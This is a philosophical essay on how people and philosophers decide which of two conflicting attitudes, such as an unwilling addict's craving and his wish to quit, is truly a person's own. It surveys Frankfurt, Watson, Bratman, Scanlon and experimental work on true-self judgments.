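# True-self and deep-self judgments about which conflicting attitude is really one's own

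## What does it mean to ask which of two conflicting attitudes is a person's own?

People sometimes want things they wish they did not want, or feel drawn to something they believe to be wrong. A judgment about someone's "deep self" or "true self" picks out one side of such a conflict as belonging to the person more fully than the other. The modern philosophical debate about these judgments dates from the early 1970s, and much of it concerns when people are responsible for what they do. Psychologists came to the subject later, aiming to measure which side people pick.

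Two cases recur in these discussions. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a narcotics addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might free him from his desire for the drug. The desire is too strong, and he takes the drug every time. The other case is Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is morally wrong and coaches gay people in techniques for resisting their attractions. He is attracted to men himself and talks openly about this as part of his own struggle. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe used Mark's story in an experiment, and Faraci and Shoemaker reprint it in full in *Good Selves, True Selves*. The story closely resembles that of a real person, Mark Pierpont, a gay evangelical preacher who urged others to seek a "cure". Knobe wrote about Pierpont in a *New York Times*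 article, which the Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?* discusses.

An attitude is a state of mind directed at something, such as wanting a drink, fearing a dog, or believing that lying is wrong. An itch is not an attitude, since it is not about anything. Both of the addict's attitudes exist, and so do both of Mark's. In a later essay, which the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes at length in *Reasons and Passions* (2002), Frankfurt called it a "gross literal truth" that everything in a person's mind is that person's. But he thought this obscured a distinction. When a doctor taps a man's knee and the leg jerks, the movement is his, yet he did not kick. Perhaps some desires belong to a person only in the way the jerk does. Scanlon is also willing to use "mine" in the broad sense, but he points out that it requires little. If a neuroscientist planted a desire in someone by stimulating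 their brain, the desire would be theirs in this sense. So whoever asks which attitude is really the addict's must have a narrower sense in mind.

Frankfurt's terms for describing such conflicts are now standard. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. The addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire to refrain. Both are first-order because their objects are actions, though the desire to refrain is easily mistaken for a second-order one. He also has a second-order desire to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt based his theory of ownership on second-order desires. Mark's case is slightly different because his attraction conflicts with a belief about right and wrong, though presumably he also wants to be rid of the attraction.

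### Strength, avowal and ownership

One could hold that the stronger of two conflicting attitudes is the person's own, but that leaves no room for the thought that makes the addict's case interesting, which is that he has lost to something. People usually take a desire's strength to be its pull on what the person does, and by that measure the addict's craving is stronger on every occasion. The craving would then be his own, and his years of resistance would be a feeble interference with it. Frankfurt describes him as "helplessly violated by his own desires", where "own" can only have the gross literal sense.

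Avowal is no better a test of which attitude is a person's own. To avow a desire is to say, aloud or inwardly, that one has it, and people are sometimes wrong about this. Frankfurt allowed that a person may want something without knowing it, or while sincerely believing that they do not want it. Scanlon agrees that an attitude can belong to someone who never notices it, if it best explains how they behave and what they fail to think of. "Avow" can also mean standing behind an attitude rather than just admitting to it. Mark admits his attraction in front of other people but does not stand behind it. Standing behind an attitude is much closer to what philosophers have meant by making it one's own, but it may not be enough, since a man might stand behind a conviction only because his family would otherwise disown him.

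Scanlon gives the example of a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important, but doesn't think of them when he makes plans with other people. He has learned to stop before committing himself and reconsider the plan with her in mind. His considered view therefore governs what he does, and he would express it if asked. Yet his wife could reasonably regret that he needs the routine. Scanlon thinks it would be odd to tell her that his spontaneous reactions are not fully his own, given how much such reactions matter between people who love each other. If Scanlon is right, an attitude can be a person's own, in a sense that other people have reason to care about, even when the person neither acts on it nor approves of it.

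### Deep self and true self

"Deep self" is mostly a philosopher's term for whatever part of a person's psychology makes an action attributable to them when the action expresses it. "True self" is mostly a psychologist's term for what ordinary people take someone to be "deep down". Faraci and Shoemaker note this difference in usage but, like many writers, treat the terms as interchangeable. One reason to keep them separate is that a philosopher who posits a deep self must explain what it consists of, and critics can test that explanation against cases. The true self is an everyday idea, which could be confused or empty and still shape how people treat one another.

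The everyday idea of a true self is also narrower than the idea of a self. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman illustrate this with Scrooge in *The True Self*. Readers take the miser and the cheerful benefactor to be the same man, but they tend to feel that the benefactor is who he was all along. *The True Self* also lists conflicts like the addict's and Mark's as real-life examples, in which both desires fall within the self but people take one of them to be more authentic.

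### Three questions in one phrase

Talk of the true self runs together three questions that can have unrelated answers.

One question is whether some of a person's attitudes really are more their own than others, and if so, what makes them so. Philosophers have proposed second-order desires, judgments about what is good, and lasting emotional cares. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self, as people ordinarily think of it, is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They observe that what people count as part of someone's true self depends on their own values. They also observe that no evidence seems able to count against a claim about what a person is like deep down, since people will call even the "hopelessly miserable and knavish" good underneath. This is a serious objection to the everyday idea, but it is less clear that it applies to a philosopher who defines the deep self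 as the set of a person's lasting cares, because what people do and feel is evidence of what they care about. Such a philosopher still has to explain why cares, rather than something else, make up the deep self.

Another question is what would follow from ownership. If the craving is not the addict's own, does he deserve less blame for taking the drug, and should a friend who is holding his money refuse to hand it over when he begs for it? Scanlon separates two reasons for asking whether an attitude belongs to someone. We may want to know whether it can count for or against them in a moral appraisal, or whether it makes them who they are. He thinks the answers can differ, and that attitudes a person rejects can still count in a moral appraisal. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel of a person who is greedy, envious or cold but behaves perfectly through a huge effort of will. Scanlon would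 count the envy as a fault even though the person disapproves of it and never acts on it, but it does not follow that the envy is part of who they are.

Many people would have told Pierpont to look within and be true to himself. That advice assumes both that the attraction is the real Pierpont and that people ought to live by whatever is most truly theirs. The two assumptions are separable. Someone could grant that the attraction is his in the deepest sense and still think he is entitled to live by his religion, while someone else could think the faith is just as much his and urge him to give it up because it harms him.

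Experiments have tested how people in fact judge which attitude is someone's own. The main finding is that people tend to place in the true self whatever they themselves regard as morally good. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the original studies. They again found that people see a change for the better as truer to someone than a change for the worse, though the effect was smaller than in the original work.

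The empirical question bears on the others because philosophers rely on their own reactions to cases, and psychologists study judgments of that kind. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that philosophers have misread their reaction to the addict who rejects his craving. He describes Sandra, who feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she did not, because all her friends use it and she would like to fit in. If rejecting an attitude put it outside the true self, people should see her aversion as foreign to her, but Knobe says they tend to see it as part of her true self. On his account, people see the addict's craving as foreign simply because heroin is bad for people. If he is right, the common reaction to the addict gives little support to the theory that endorsement makes a desire one's own. The theory might still be true, but it would need other support.

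### Attributability and accountability

In the philosophy of responsibility, the key term is attributability. An action is attributable to someone when it reflects on them, so that appraising the action is partly appraising the person. According to Faraci and Shoemaker, theories of attributability all separate some privileged part of a person's psychology from what they call "psychic junk", meaning random thoughts, stray impulses and compulsive urges. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses the privileged part, which requires that the privileged part cause the action and that the action be in harmony with it. Faraci and Shoemaker credit the harmony condition to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. It rules out cases like that of a host who is so anxious to please his guests that he blurts out something insulting. The remark does not express his regard for them, even though that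 regard caused it.

Attributability is weaker than liability to blame or punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes how an argument between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson clarified the difference. In 1990 Wolf objected to theories that rest responsibility on what she called the real self, and her central example was an earlier theory of Watson's. A traumatic childhood might give someone cruel values, so that his cruelty flows from his real self even though he might never have been able to form better values. Wolf thought that attributing the cruel act to him was a superficial kind of responsibility, and that blame in the full sense required something deeper. In his 1996 reply, Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than attribution, but he denied that attribution is superficial, because it concerns what a person stands for.

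Watson accordingly distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. In the attributability sense, as Levy summarizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is responsible for an action that is "expressive of who she is and where she stands on questions of value". Calling someone's conduct shoddy already blames them in this sense, because it traces the conduct to a fault in them. Accountability adds a demand, and some adverse response if the person fails to meet it. Because such responses can be unfair, Watson held that people should not face sanctions unless they had a reasonable chance to avoid them. Control therefore matters much more to accountability than to attributability. Others can accurately judge the man with the terrible childhood to be cruel, but his history gives them a reason to withhold sanctions.

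Accountability is still connected to attributability. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's detailed notes on Watson's essay, quotes him as saying that accountability blame responds to the faults that the other kind of blame identifies. If an action is not attributable to someone, there is no such fault to respond to. In the case of a hypnotised man, Watson holds that lack of control matters to attributability only as a sign that the conduct was not the man's own, whereas many people would say that he is not responsible because he lacked control. A theory of the deep self then has to explain how hypnosis breaks the link between the man's deep self and his conduct.

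The student objects that people blame the dead, who cannot feel anyone's disapproval, so liability to sanctions may be the wrong way to explain what accountability adds. The objection seems fair, but it counts more against Watson's explanation than against the distinction, since judging that a dead tyrant was cruel is still different from resenting him for it. Other philosophers go further and hold that there is only one kind of moral responsibility.

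On Watson's terms, if the craving is foreign to Frankfurt's addict, then taking the drug is not attributable to him and the question of sanctions does not arise. If the craving is his own, it is still doubtful whether anyone could fairly punish him when he has tried everything to get rid of it. Finding that Mark's attraction is truly his own would give people grounds to blame him only if they already shared his belief that it was a fault.

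### Conflicting evidence about one person

A value learner is a system that infers what a person values from evidence such as choices, statements or ratings, and acts on the result. Its evidence about the addict would conflict, because he buys heroin every week and says every week that he wants to stop. Choices are mainly evidence of strength and statements mainly evidence of avowal, so a system that relied on his purchases would help him find the drug, and one that relied on his statements would help him avoid it. Averaging the two would treat him as someone who moderately wants heroin, which describes neither of his attitudes. More data of the same kind would not help much, because his attitudes really do conflict. The designers might instead ask other people what he really wants. The answers would show what those people judge, and if Knobe is right, that depends a good deal on what they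 think of heroin.

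## Does a desire become one's own because the person wants to be moved by it?

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire becomes a person's own because the person wants to be moved by it. He reached this view by asking what separates persons from other creatures, and he thought it was the structure of the will more than the power to reason. Watson reprinted Frankfurt's essay beside his own objection to it in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt revised his answer several times over the following decades, partly to meet that objection.

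A person can want to do something while wanting much more to do something else. Frankfurt therefore used the word "will" only for an effective desire, which is one that moves someone to act or would move them if they acted. This means that a person's will can differ from what they intend. A man may firmly intend to stay at home this evening, but if he goes to the bar because he wants a drink, his desire for a drink is his will.

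A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and may arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, which is a desire that a certain first-order desire move one to act. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work does have a second-order volition. He must already want to concentrate to some extent, or he would have no such desire to be moved by.

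Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". He counted all animals and very young children as wantons, and thought adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may be clever enough to plan and to put off one pleasure for another, but takes no interest in which of his desires moves him.

On this theory, a person identifies with a desire by forming a second-order volition in its favour, which makes the desire more truly his own and withdraws him from the desire that conflicts with it. Frankfurt placed almost no limits on the person's grounds for doing this. They need not be moral, and the person may give the matter no serious thought. A thief who wants his greed to overcome his pity has made the greed his own, even if everyone else disapproves of greed.

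### The three addicts

The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The craving always moves him instead. Even so, only the desire to refrain is his own in the narrow sense. His will is not free because it is not the will he wants. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

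The wanton addict has the same physical addiction. He may have the same two first-order desires, perhaps because somebody has conditioned him to feel an aversion to the drug. He too acts on the craving, but neither desire is more his own than the other. Frankfurt would not call him neutral, since that would suggest he finds both desires equally acceptable, when he has never considered whether either is. His will is not free, but he does not miss that freedom, because he would not prefer a different will.

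Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would take steps to renew his desire for the drug if it began to fade. The craving that moves him is his own. He still lacks freedom of the will, because the addiction would have driven him to the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. The philosopher Greenspan says that Frankfurt is commonly misread as calling this man's will free on the grounds that he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Yet the addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, since his craving moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to.

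Greenspan adds that when she was trying to give up cigarettes, she minded smoking them but not wanting them, and would have been content to keep the desire if she could have dropped the habit. On her reading, Frankfurt could have granted her free will if she had managed not to smoke, however strong the urge remained, because a person can have an unwelcome craving all their life without it ever becoming their will.

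### Why should a second-order desire have any authority?

In his 1975 essay *Free Agency*, Watson objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. The addict has a craving and an aversion, and Frankfurt appeals to a further desire, that the aversion should prevail, to settle which of the two is really the addict's. Watson replies that being about another desire gives this one no special standing, so it merely increases "the number of contenders". A person could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires prevails as the wanton is to which of his first-order desires does.

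Frankfurt might answer that the second-order desire has authority because it, too, is the person's own. By his theory, the person must then have a third-order desire in favour of it, and the same question arises about that one. If the series never ends, each desire's authority depends on that of another desire, which is still in doubt. If the series ends, the highest desire has authority without being endorsed by another, and Frankfurt has to explain why a first-order desire could not have authority in the same way.

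*Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (Stump, 1988) discusses a different worry, raised by Irving Thalberg. Thalberg asked why people should identify with their higher-order volitions when Freud and others had shown that the "darker, savage, and nonrational aspects" of a person are at least as important. The higher-order volitions might be only the respectable part of someone's mind, and no more representative of the whole person than the rest.

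Stump defends Frankfurt with a story adapted from the Bible, in which Tamar's half-brother rapes her and she bears his son. She wants to cherish the boy, but she also recoils from him because he has his father's face, and one bad day she hits him. Afterwards she could think that she loves her son and lost control of herself, or that the sad truth is that she hates him. Stump points out that if Tamar takes the second view and sides with the darker desire, she does so by forming a second-order volition in its favour. That seems right about what taking sides involves. But Thalberg can still ask whose hatred it is if Tamar repents. She has then taken a stand against it, but it is not obvious that this makes it any less hers.

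Stump also proposes changing the theory so that a person forms a second-order volition only when her reasoning, however hasty or confused, presents the first-order desire as good to pursue. A third-order volition would usually just repeat the same reasoning, so the series ends after two or three orders. This stops the regress by giving the authority to a judgement about what is good, but a theory of that kind may not need second-order desires at all. Stump also argues that nobody could be a person without a reasoning faculty. Even if that is so, everyone has such a faculty, and it does not follow that its conclusions show what is distinctively one person's own.

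### Commitment and decision

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He accepted that there was no theoretical limit to the orders of desire, and said that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming ever higher ones. He also thought that severe, unresolved conflict among a person's second-order desires could leave him with no second-order volition, as a bystander to his own motives. His solution to the regress was decisive commitment. When a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If someone asks whether he wants to have that second-order desire, he can properly reply that the question does not arise.

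Watson thought the reply was either weak or a concession. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to form desires of a still higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment does make the desire the man's own, then the order of the desire doesn't matter, and he could just as well commit himself to a course of action without thinking about his desires. Watson believed people usually do this, and he built his own theory on their judgements about what is worth doing. The second half of his dilemma is more damaging, because Frankfurt never explained commitment except by saying that it left no further questions.

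Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), whose argument Peeters (2016) sets out in an undergraduate essay, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt admitted that his earlier remarks had been "terribly obscure" but denied that stopping had to be arbitrary. Someone adding up a column of figures could always check the sum again, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict in what he wants, and expects to find none, can decide that the matter is closed. That decision makes the desire fully his own. A rival desire may be as strong as before, but the conflict is now between that desire and the person, rather than between two of his desires.

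The comparison with arithmetic is least convincing in cases like the addict's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people can decide to stop checking even while they think they may have reason to revise the answer later. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes objects that the model does not fit a person in real inner conflict, who has to embrace one desire over another. A sum also has a right answer before anyone adds it up, and getting the same answer repeatedly is evidence that it is right. On Frankfurt's view, the decision makes the desire the person's own, so there was no earlier fact about ownership to get right. An addict might decide on Sunday night that he has finished with heroin and by Wednesday think of the decision as a passing mood. He no longer stands behind the decision, but he has not miscalculated, and Watson's question about second-order desires now applies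 to the decision.

David Velleman doubted that deciding against a desire puts it outside the person. His example was Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. According to Peeters, Velleman thought that the effort to disown his hatred made the man ill, and that Frankfurt was recommending the same effort as a cure. Frankfurt replied that identification, unlike repression, does not require hiding a desire from consciousness. This is a fair reply to the charge that his cure is what causes the illness, since a man can know that he hates his father and refuse to act on it, but it leaves open whether the hatred has stopped being his. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *In Defense of Ambivalence* that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. If they are right, wholeheartedness is a doubtful ideal, but it could still be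 what makes a desire someone's own.

### Satisfaction and fatigue

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt looked for something that could end the series without being another attitude. He called it satisfaction and defined it as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", where "its" refers to the person's whole psychic system. A satisfied person need not believe that things are good, feel contented, or intend to leave things as they are. Suppose a recovered addict wants not to be moved by his remaining craving. He is satisfied with that attitude if he has no inclination to change it. Because satisfaction is an absence and not a desire, the question of whether he endorses it does not arise, and the regress cannot start.

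This stops the regress, but it makes the satisfied person look rather like the wanton, who also has no inclination to rearrange his desires. Rostbøll (2004) presses this objection in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*. Frankfurt had tried to prevent it by adding that the absence of this inclination must be neither deliberately contrived nor "wantonly unselfconscious", which presumably means that the person is somewhat aware of his own motives. Peeters asks how an absence can be reflective if, as Frankfurt also says, the person does not have to do anything.

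After twenty years, the unwilling addict might have failed at every cure and stopped thinking about quitting. He might no longer even wish that the craving would go away, though he is not at all pleased to be an addict. Nothing in him resists the craving any more, so by the test of satisfaction it seems to have become his own simply because it lasted longer than his resistance.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) accepts conclusions of this sort. He writes that people may accept their motives with approval or "in weary resignation", and that in both cases the motives become authentic expressions of who they are. He had also changed his starting point since 1971, when he held that a person makes a desire his own by forming a second-order volition. In the later lectures, being identified with what is in one's mind is "the default condition", and keeping something out takes effort.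 He gives the example of a father who keeps out a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. The desire gives the father no reason to shoot, not even a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh.

Resignation can look like ownership. A shy man who has given up wishing he were bold may say that shyness is just how he is, and there is no reason to correct him. Exhaustion and illness are harder for Frankfurt to explain. Velleman pointed out that a depressed person may have no inclination to change because depression has sapped the will. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* identifies a related problem in melancholic depression, where a person may fail to form the desire she most wants to act on. If she shows no sign of wanting to change, that may be a symptom of her illness and shouldn't be read as consent.

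If satisfaction is only the absence of resistance to a desire, it does not distinguish endorsing the desire from being too tired to resist it. Frankfurt could add that the absence must not be due to exhaustion or illness. If the tired addict would want to be rid of his craving again after a month's rest, he has not accepted it. The addition is sensible, but the absence of resistance is then no longer enough, because its cause also matters.

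A person can reach harmony more quickly by changing her second-order volition to match her desire. *It's Easy Being Free* considers a woman whose second-order volition conflicts with the desire she acts on, and asks why she should not do this. People readily change how they see themselves when they face such conflicts. Greenspan describes deciding, before she started writing a paper, that she needed to smoke while she wrote. If she had really convinced herself, she would have been a willing addict until the paper was finished. But it is hard to believe that needing to finish a paper could make the craving hers in any deep sense.

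### Caring about something over time

Frankfurt's 2004 lectures, published in 2005, contain a better answer to Greenspan's case. A person may not resist an idle urge to flick away a crumb, but he wouldn't mind if the urge disappeared. Caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it. A person who cares feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and is ready to revive it if it fades. By this measure, the willing addict cares about his drug, but Greenspan's smoker does not care about smoking, because she would be glad to lose the urge once the paper was done.

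Frankfurt thought that some caring is beyond a person's control. Parents can't stop loving a child by deciding to. Someone may judge an action appropriate, or even required, and then find that he cannot bring himself to do it. Frankfurt called such limits volitional necessities and thought they were the foundation of a person's reasons. People can work out what they should care about only from what they care about already. On this view, a desire's authority ultimately rests on something the person did not choose, so there is no choice for Watson to question.

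But the unwilling addict can't will his craving away either. Frankfurt can reply that the addict does not care about heroin, since he would be delighted if the desire faded, while a father would be appalled to find his love for his son fading. This gives the right result in both cases, but it relies on what each man wants his desires to be, which is again a second-order desire. Caring does differ from a passing wish, because it lasts and the person cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. This gives Frankfurt more to say to Watson than he had in 1971, though he still has to explain why lasting attitudes should count for more. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who ask him for firmer moral foundations have often missed his purpose, which was to show how people can avoid caring about things passively.

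### Bratman's policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman kept the hierarchy but put policies at the top. A policy, in his sense, is a general intention, such as the intention to wear a seat belt whenever one drives. A review of his book *Structures of Agency* describes "self-governing policies" as policies about how to weight considerations in deciding what to do. The addict might adopt a policy of giving his craving no weight when he plans his evenings or his spending, even though he would still feel it.

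Bratman explains the authority of such policies by their role in organizing a person's life over time, not by their being of a higher order. People need plans and policies to fit what they do on Friday to what they decided on Monday. Policies also connect a person's intentions across the years, and followers of John Locke have thought that continuity of roughly this sort makes someone the same person over time. Bratman therefore takes policies to constitute the standpoint from which the agent decides. A person can want two incompatible things without being irrational, but self-governing policies are subject to a rational demand for consistency, as De Mello Ribeiro (2022) notes in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*.

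This is a stronger reply to Watson than anything in Frankfurt's early work. The addict's policy determines how much the craving and the aversion each count, so it is not just another attitude competing with them. Bratman also did not invent policies just to stop the regress, since he had developed his theory of planning for other purposes.

But a person can keep following a policy after losing their attachment to it. A man who grew up in a family that never showed grief may still plan visits and letters around that rule, even though he is sorry that he lives by it. Bratman could require that people be satisfied with their policies, but then he would have to deal with fatigue, as Frankfurt did. The husband in Scanlon's example raises a different problem. His rule of reconsidering plans with his wife in mind is close to what Bratman describes, and it explains well why his considered concern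 for her is his own, but it does not explain why she should regret that he needs the rule.

### Could someone implant the whole hierarchy?

Frankfurt and Bratman both look at how a person's attitudes fit together, and in principle somebody else could have arranged the fit. Suppose a drug dealer with very advanced neuroscience gives a man a craving for heroin overnight, along with a wholehearted desire to be moved by it, no inclination to change, and policies that make room for heroin in his week. The critics whom Stump discusses argue that this willing addict is just as much a puppet as a man in whom the dealer has planted only the craving. Watson raised the same problem about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who might well have effective second-order volitions even though their society conditions them to want the lives it gives them. He admitted that his own theory faced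 this problem too.

Frankfurt was willing to accept the case. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he imagined a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately made an addict. He said both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. In later lectures, he argued more generally that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with their attitudes, whatever caused them, rather than by helping to produce their characters, as Aristotle had held. He thought responsibility depends on the "current effort to define and to manage ourselves", and that a harmonious will could be free even if it arose by blind chance.

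He has a good argument. Nobody creates their own character from nothing, and if an outside origin were enough to make an attitude foreign, no attitude would be anyone's own. Critics have to explain what is wrong with the dealer's work that is not also wrong with an ordinary upbringing. One possible answer is that children can gradually question what their parents teach them, whereas the dealer bypasses the man's judgement.

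Stump tries to turn this into a proof that nobody can implant a second-order volition. On her version of the theory, such a volition has to come from the person's own reasoning. If a manipulator plants an occasional thought, the victim accepts or rejects it by reasoning, so the resulting volition is the victim's. If the manipulator plants thoughts continuously, the victim is no longer a person. But the dealer's method falls between these two cases. In one night he changes the standards by which the man accepts or rejects thoughts, then leaves him to reason by himself for forty years. Stump can plausibly say that the volitions the man forms later are his own, but it is less clear what she should say about the ones he has on the first morning.

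Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but is not sufficient, because it also matters how the person came to be satisfied. Frankfurt's position is easier to accept about ownership than about blame. If the man speaks of heroin a year later with settled and considered enthusiasm, a friend can hardly tell him that the enthusiasm isn't his own. But the friend may still hesitate to blame him fully for what he does to get the drug. Cases like his have led some philosophers to add conditions about a person's history to their theories of responsibility.

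## Does a desire become one's own because the person judges its object good?

Gary Watson's alternative to Frankfurt's view starts with what people think is worth doing and gives no special role to what they want to want. *Free Agency* (Watson 1975) develops this alternative in response to a puzzle about freedom. On a familiar account, people are free to the extent that they can get what they want. But anyone who does something intentionally was evidently able to do it, so the account seems to make every intentional action free, including an addict's visit to his dealer and a kleptomaniac's theft. Some philosophers had concluded that free action must escape ordinary causation. Watson thought it was enough to notice that "what one most wants" can mean either what a person desires most strongly, judging by what they end up doing, or what they rank highest. The addict gets what he desires most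 strongly, and this keeps him from getting what he values most.

### Wanting and valuing

Watson took this distinction from Plato, who wrote in the *Phaedrus* that each person has two guides, an innate desire for pleasure and an acquired judgement about what is best. David Hume also contrasted reason with the passions, but he did not think reason could motivate anyone. Watson illustrates the difference with a standard model of rational choice, in which a person gives each possible outcome a number according to how much they prefer it, weights the numbers by the probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected total. On Hume's view, people use reason only to work out the probabilities and do the arithmetic, whereas on Plato's view they also use it to set the original numbers. On Plato's view, then, judging something good already means wanting it, although people can also want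 things they do not think good at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other philosophers who also hold that judging something good can lead a person to act without any prior desire.

Two of Watson's examples show that a person can want to do something without valuing it at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees even a small merit in the act that other considerations outweigh. In the model, the mother assigns no positive number, however small, to drowning the child. A stronger urge would be harder to resist, but it would not give her any more reason to act on it.

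The father in Frankfurt's later lectures has to reject his desire to kill his son, whereas the mother doesn't have to take a stand on her urge. It has no claim on her because she sees nothing good in acting on it.

A lasting desire can be in the same position. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will give him the most fulfilling life. The celibate sees some good in sex and thinks he is giving it up for something better, while the other man does not think he is giving up anything. The comparison suggests asking whether Mark, the evangelical who resists his attraction to men, thinks he has sacrificed a kind of happiness. If he does, he places some value on what he is attracted to, even though he judges that he should not pursue it.

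An unwelcome desire can still give someone a reason of a sort to satisfy it, since leaving a strong desire unsatisfied is unpleasant. Watson replies that this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and that a cold shower or a tranquilliser might work as well as satisfying it. He also concedes that people rarely see no value at all in what they desire. More often, they value it less than the strength of their desire would suggest. An addict may think the high is worth something, but far less than his job.

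This does not make appetites in general foreign to the person. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and many would feel a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and kept hunger away. Watson's distinction depends on why a person wants something, so the object of a desire does not by itself show whether the desire reflects the person's values. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because he enjoys food.

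### The two systems

In Watson's terms, a person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, combined with their beliefs about the facts, yield their judgements about what to do, all things considered. Their motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move them to act. The two systems need not coincide, but they must overlap a good deal, because if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that they did not hold it.

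The addict's valuational system might include his health, his job and his daughter. Given these and what he knows about heroin, he judges that he should stay at home tonight. His motivational system also includes the craving, which leads him to go out and buy some. He acts intentionally and nobody forces him, but his own will prevents him from doing what he most values. Watson thinks this is why people regard compulsive actions as unfree. He argues that determinism has nothing to do with it, because a kleptomaniac's thefts would still be compulsive even if his desires to steal arose randomly.

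However, people often act against their judgement without any compulsion. A woman who thinks she ought to go to bed may watch another episode of a series, though she could presumably have switched it off. Watson admits in a footnote that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate ordinary weakness of will from compulsion. Separating them requires knowing more about what makes a desire strong, and in particular whether the person was able to act on her judgement. The distinction also has difficulty as a test of ownership, because few people would call the woman's wish to see the next episode foreign to her, even though it conflicts with her judgement just as the addict's craving conflicts with his.

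It can also be hard to tell what someone values. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The moment must be cool because someone might call a thing worthwhile only while craving it, and regret having said so afterwards. Watson accepts that few people have a coherent plan of life, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

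### Does the regress stop?

Watson thinks his own theory avoids the regress because people usually ask which action is worth doing, not which desire to have. A woman deciding whether to visit her sister in hospital thinks about her sister, the journey and the work she will miss. She doesn't normally inspect her desires and choose one to be moved by. If she judges that the visit is worth making, that judgment gives her a reason to want her desire to go to prevail over her reluctance, and she may well form this second-order volition as a result.

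One can still ask what makes the judgement the person's own. Watson answers that nobody can coherently dissociate themselves from all their values at once. To reject one value, a person has to rely on others, and someone who rejected them all would have no standpoint from which to do it. This is a better stopping point than a decision to ask no more questions. But it shows only that a person must have some values, not that each of them is equally her own, and Watson allows that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts she cannot resolve.

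In "The Problem of Rational Final Ends", a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper doubts that the regress has stopped. Watson defines values partly as the ends of a "defensible" life, and she objects that calling ends defensible does not make them so. Supposing that her favourite activity is howling at the moon, she asks why it shouldn't be part of such a life. She argues that unless Watson can say what makes some ends better than others, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. The objection is strong if Watson needs a person's values to be rationally justified, but he may not need that to say whose values they are. A man who sincerely believes, after long thought, that howling at the moon is the best way to spend an evening may be wrong, but the belief still seems to be his.

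### Estrangement from one's own judgements

Upbringing is a more serious problem for Watson, because parents and teachers instil value judgements as well as tastes. He discusses a person who was brought up to be averse to divorce but sees no justification for staying married. The person may feel guilty and even say that divorce is wicked, but Watson replies that this person does not value staying married. The aversion is like hunger or anger, since it persists whatever the person now judges. Similarly, someone with a puritanical upbringing can conclude that sexual pleasure is worthwhile, in which case the guilt is foreign to them, rather than the desire. This partly answers Thalberg's worry that theories of this kind favour the respectable part of the mind.

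The reply covers only attitudes that the person no longer accepts. Another woman with the same upbringing might still believe, in her calmest moments, that divorce is wrong, and be able to argue for that view, yet feel no allegiance to it. Michael Smith's distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it helps to describe her. He draws it in Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, using Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette. A person can know that etiquette requires answering a third-person letter in the third person, yet not care about doing so. To embrace the norm is, very roughly, to want to do what one knows it requires.

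Watson could say that the woman merely recognises a norm against divorce and does not value staying married, since he held that valuing something consists partly in wanting it in appropriate circumstances. But if her judgement becomes her own only when she wants to live by it, ownership again depends partly on a desire, and we can ask why that desire should have more authority than her others. If the judgement is enough without the desire, it can be hers by Watson's test even if she feels as distant from it as from a rule of etiquette.

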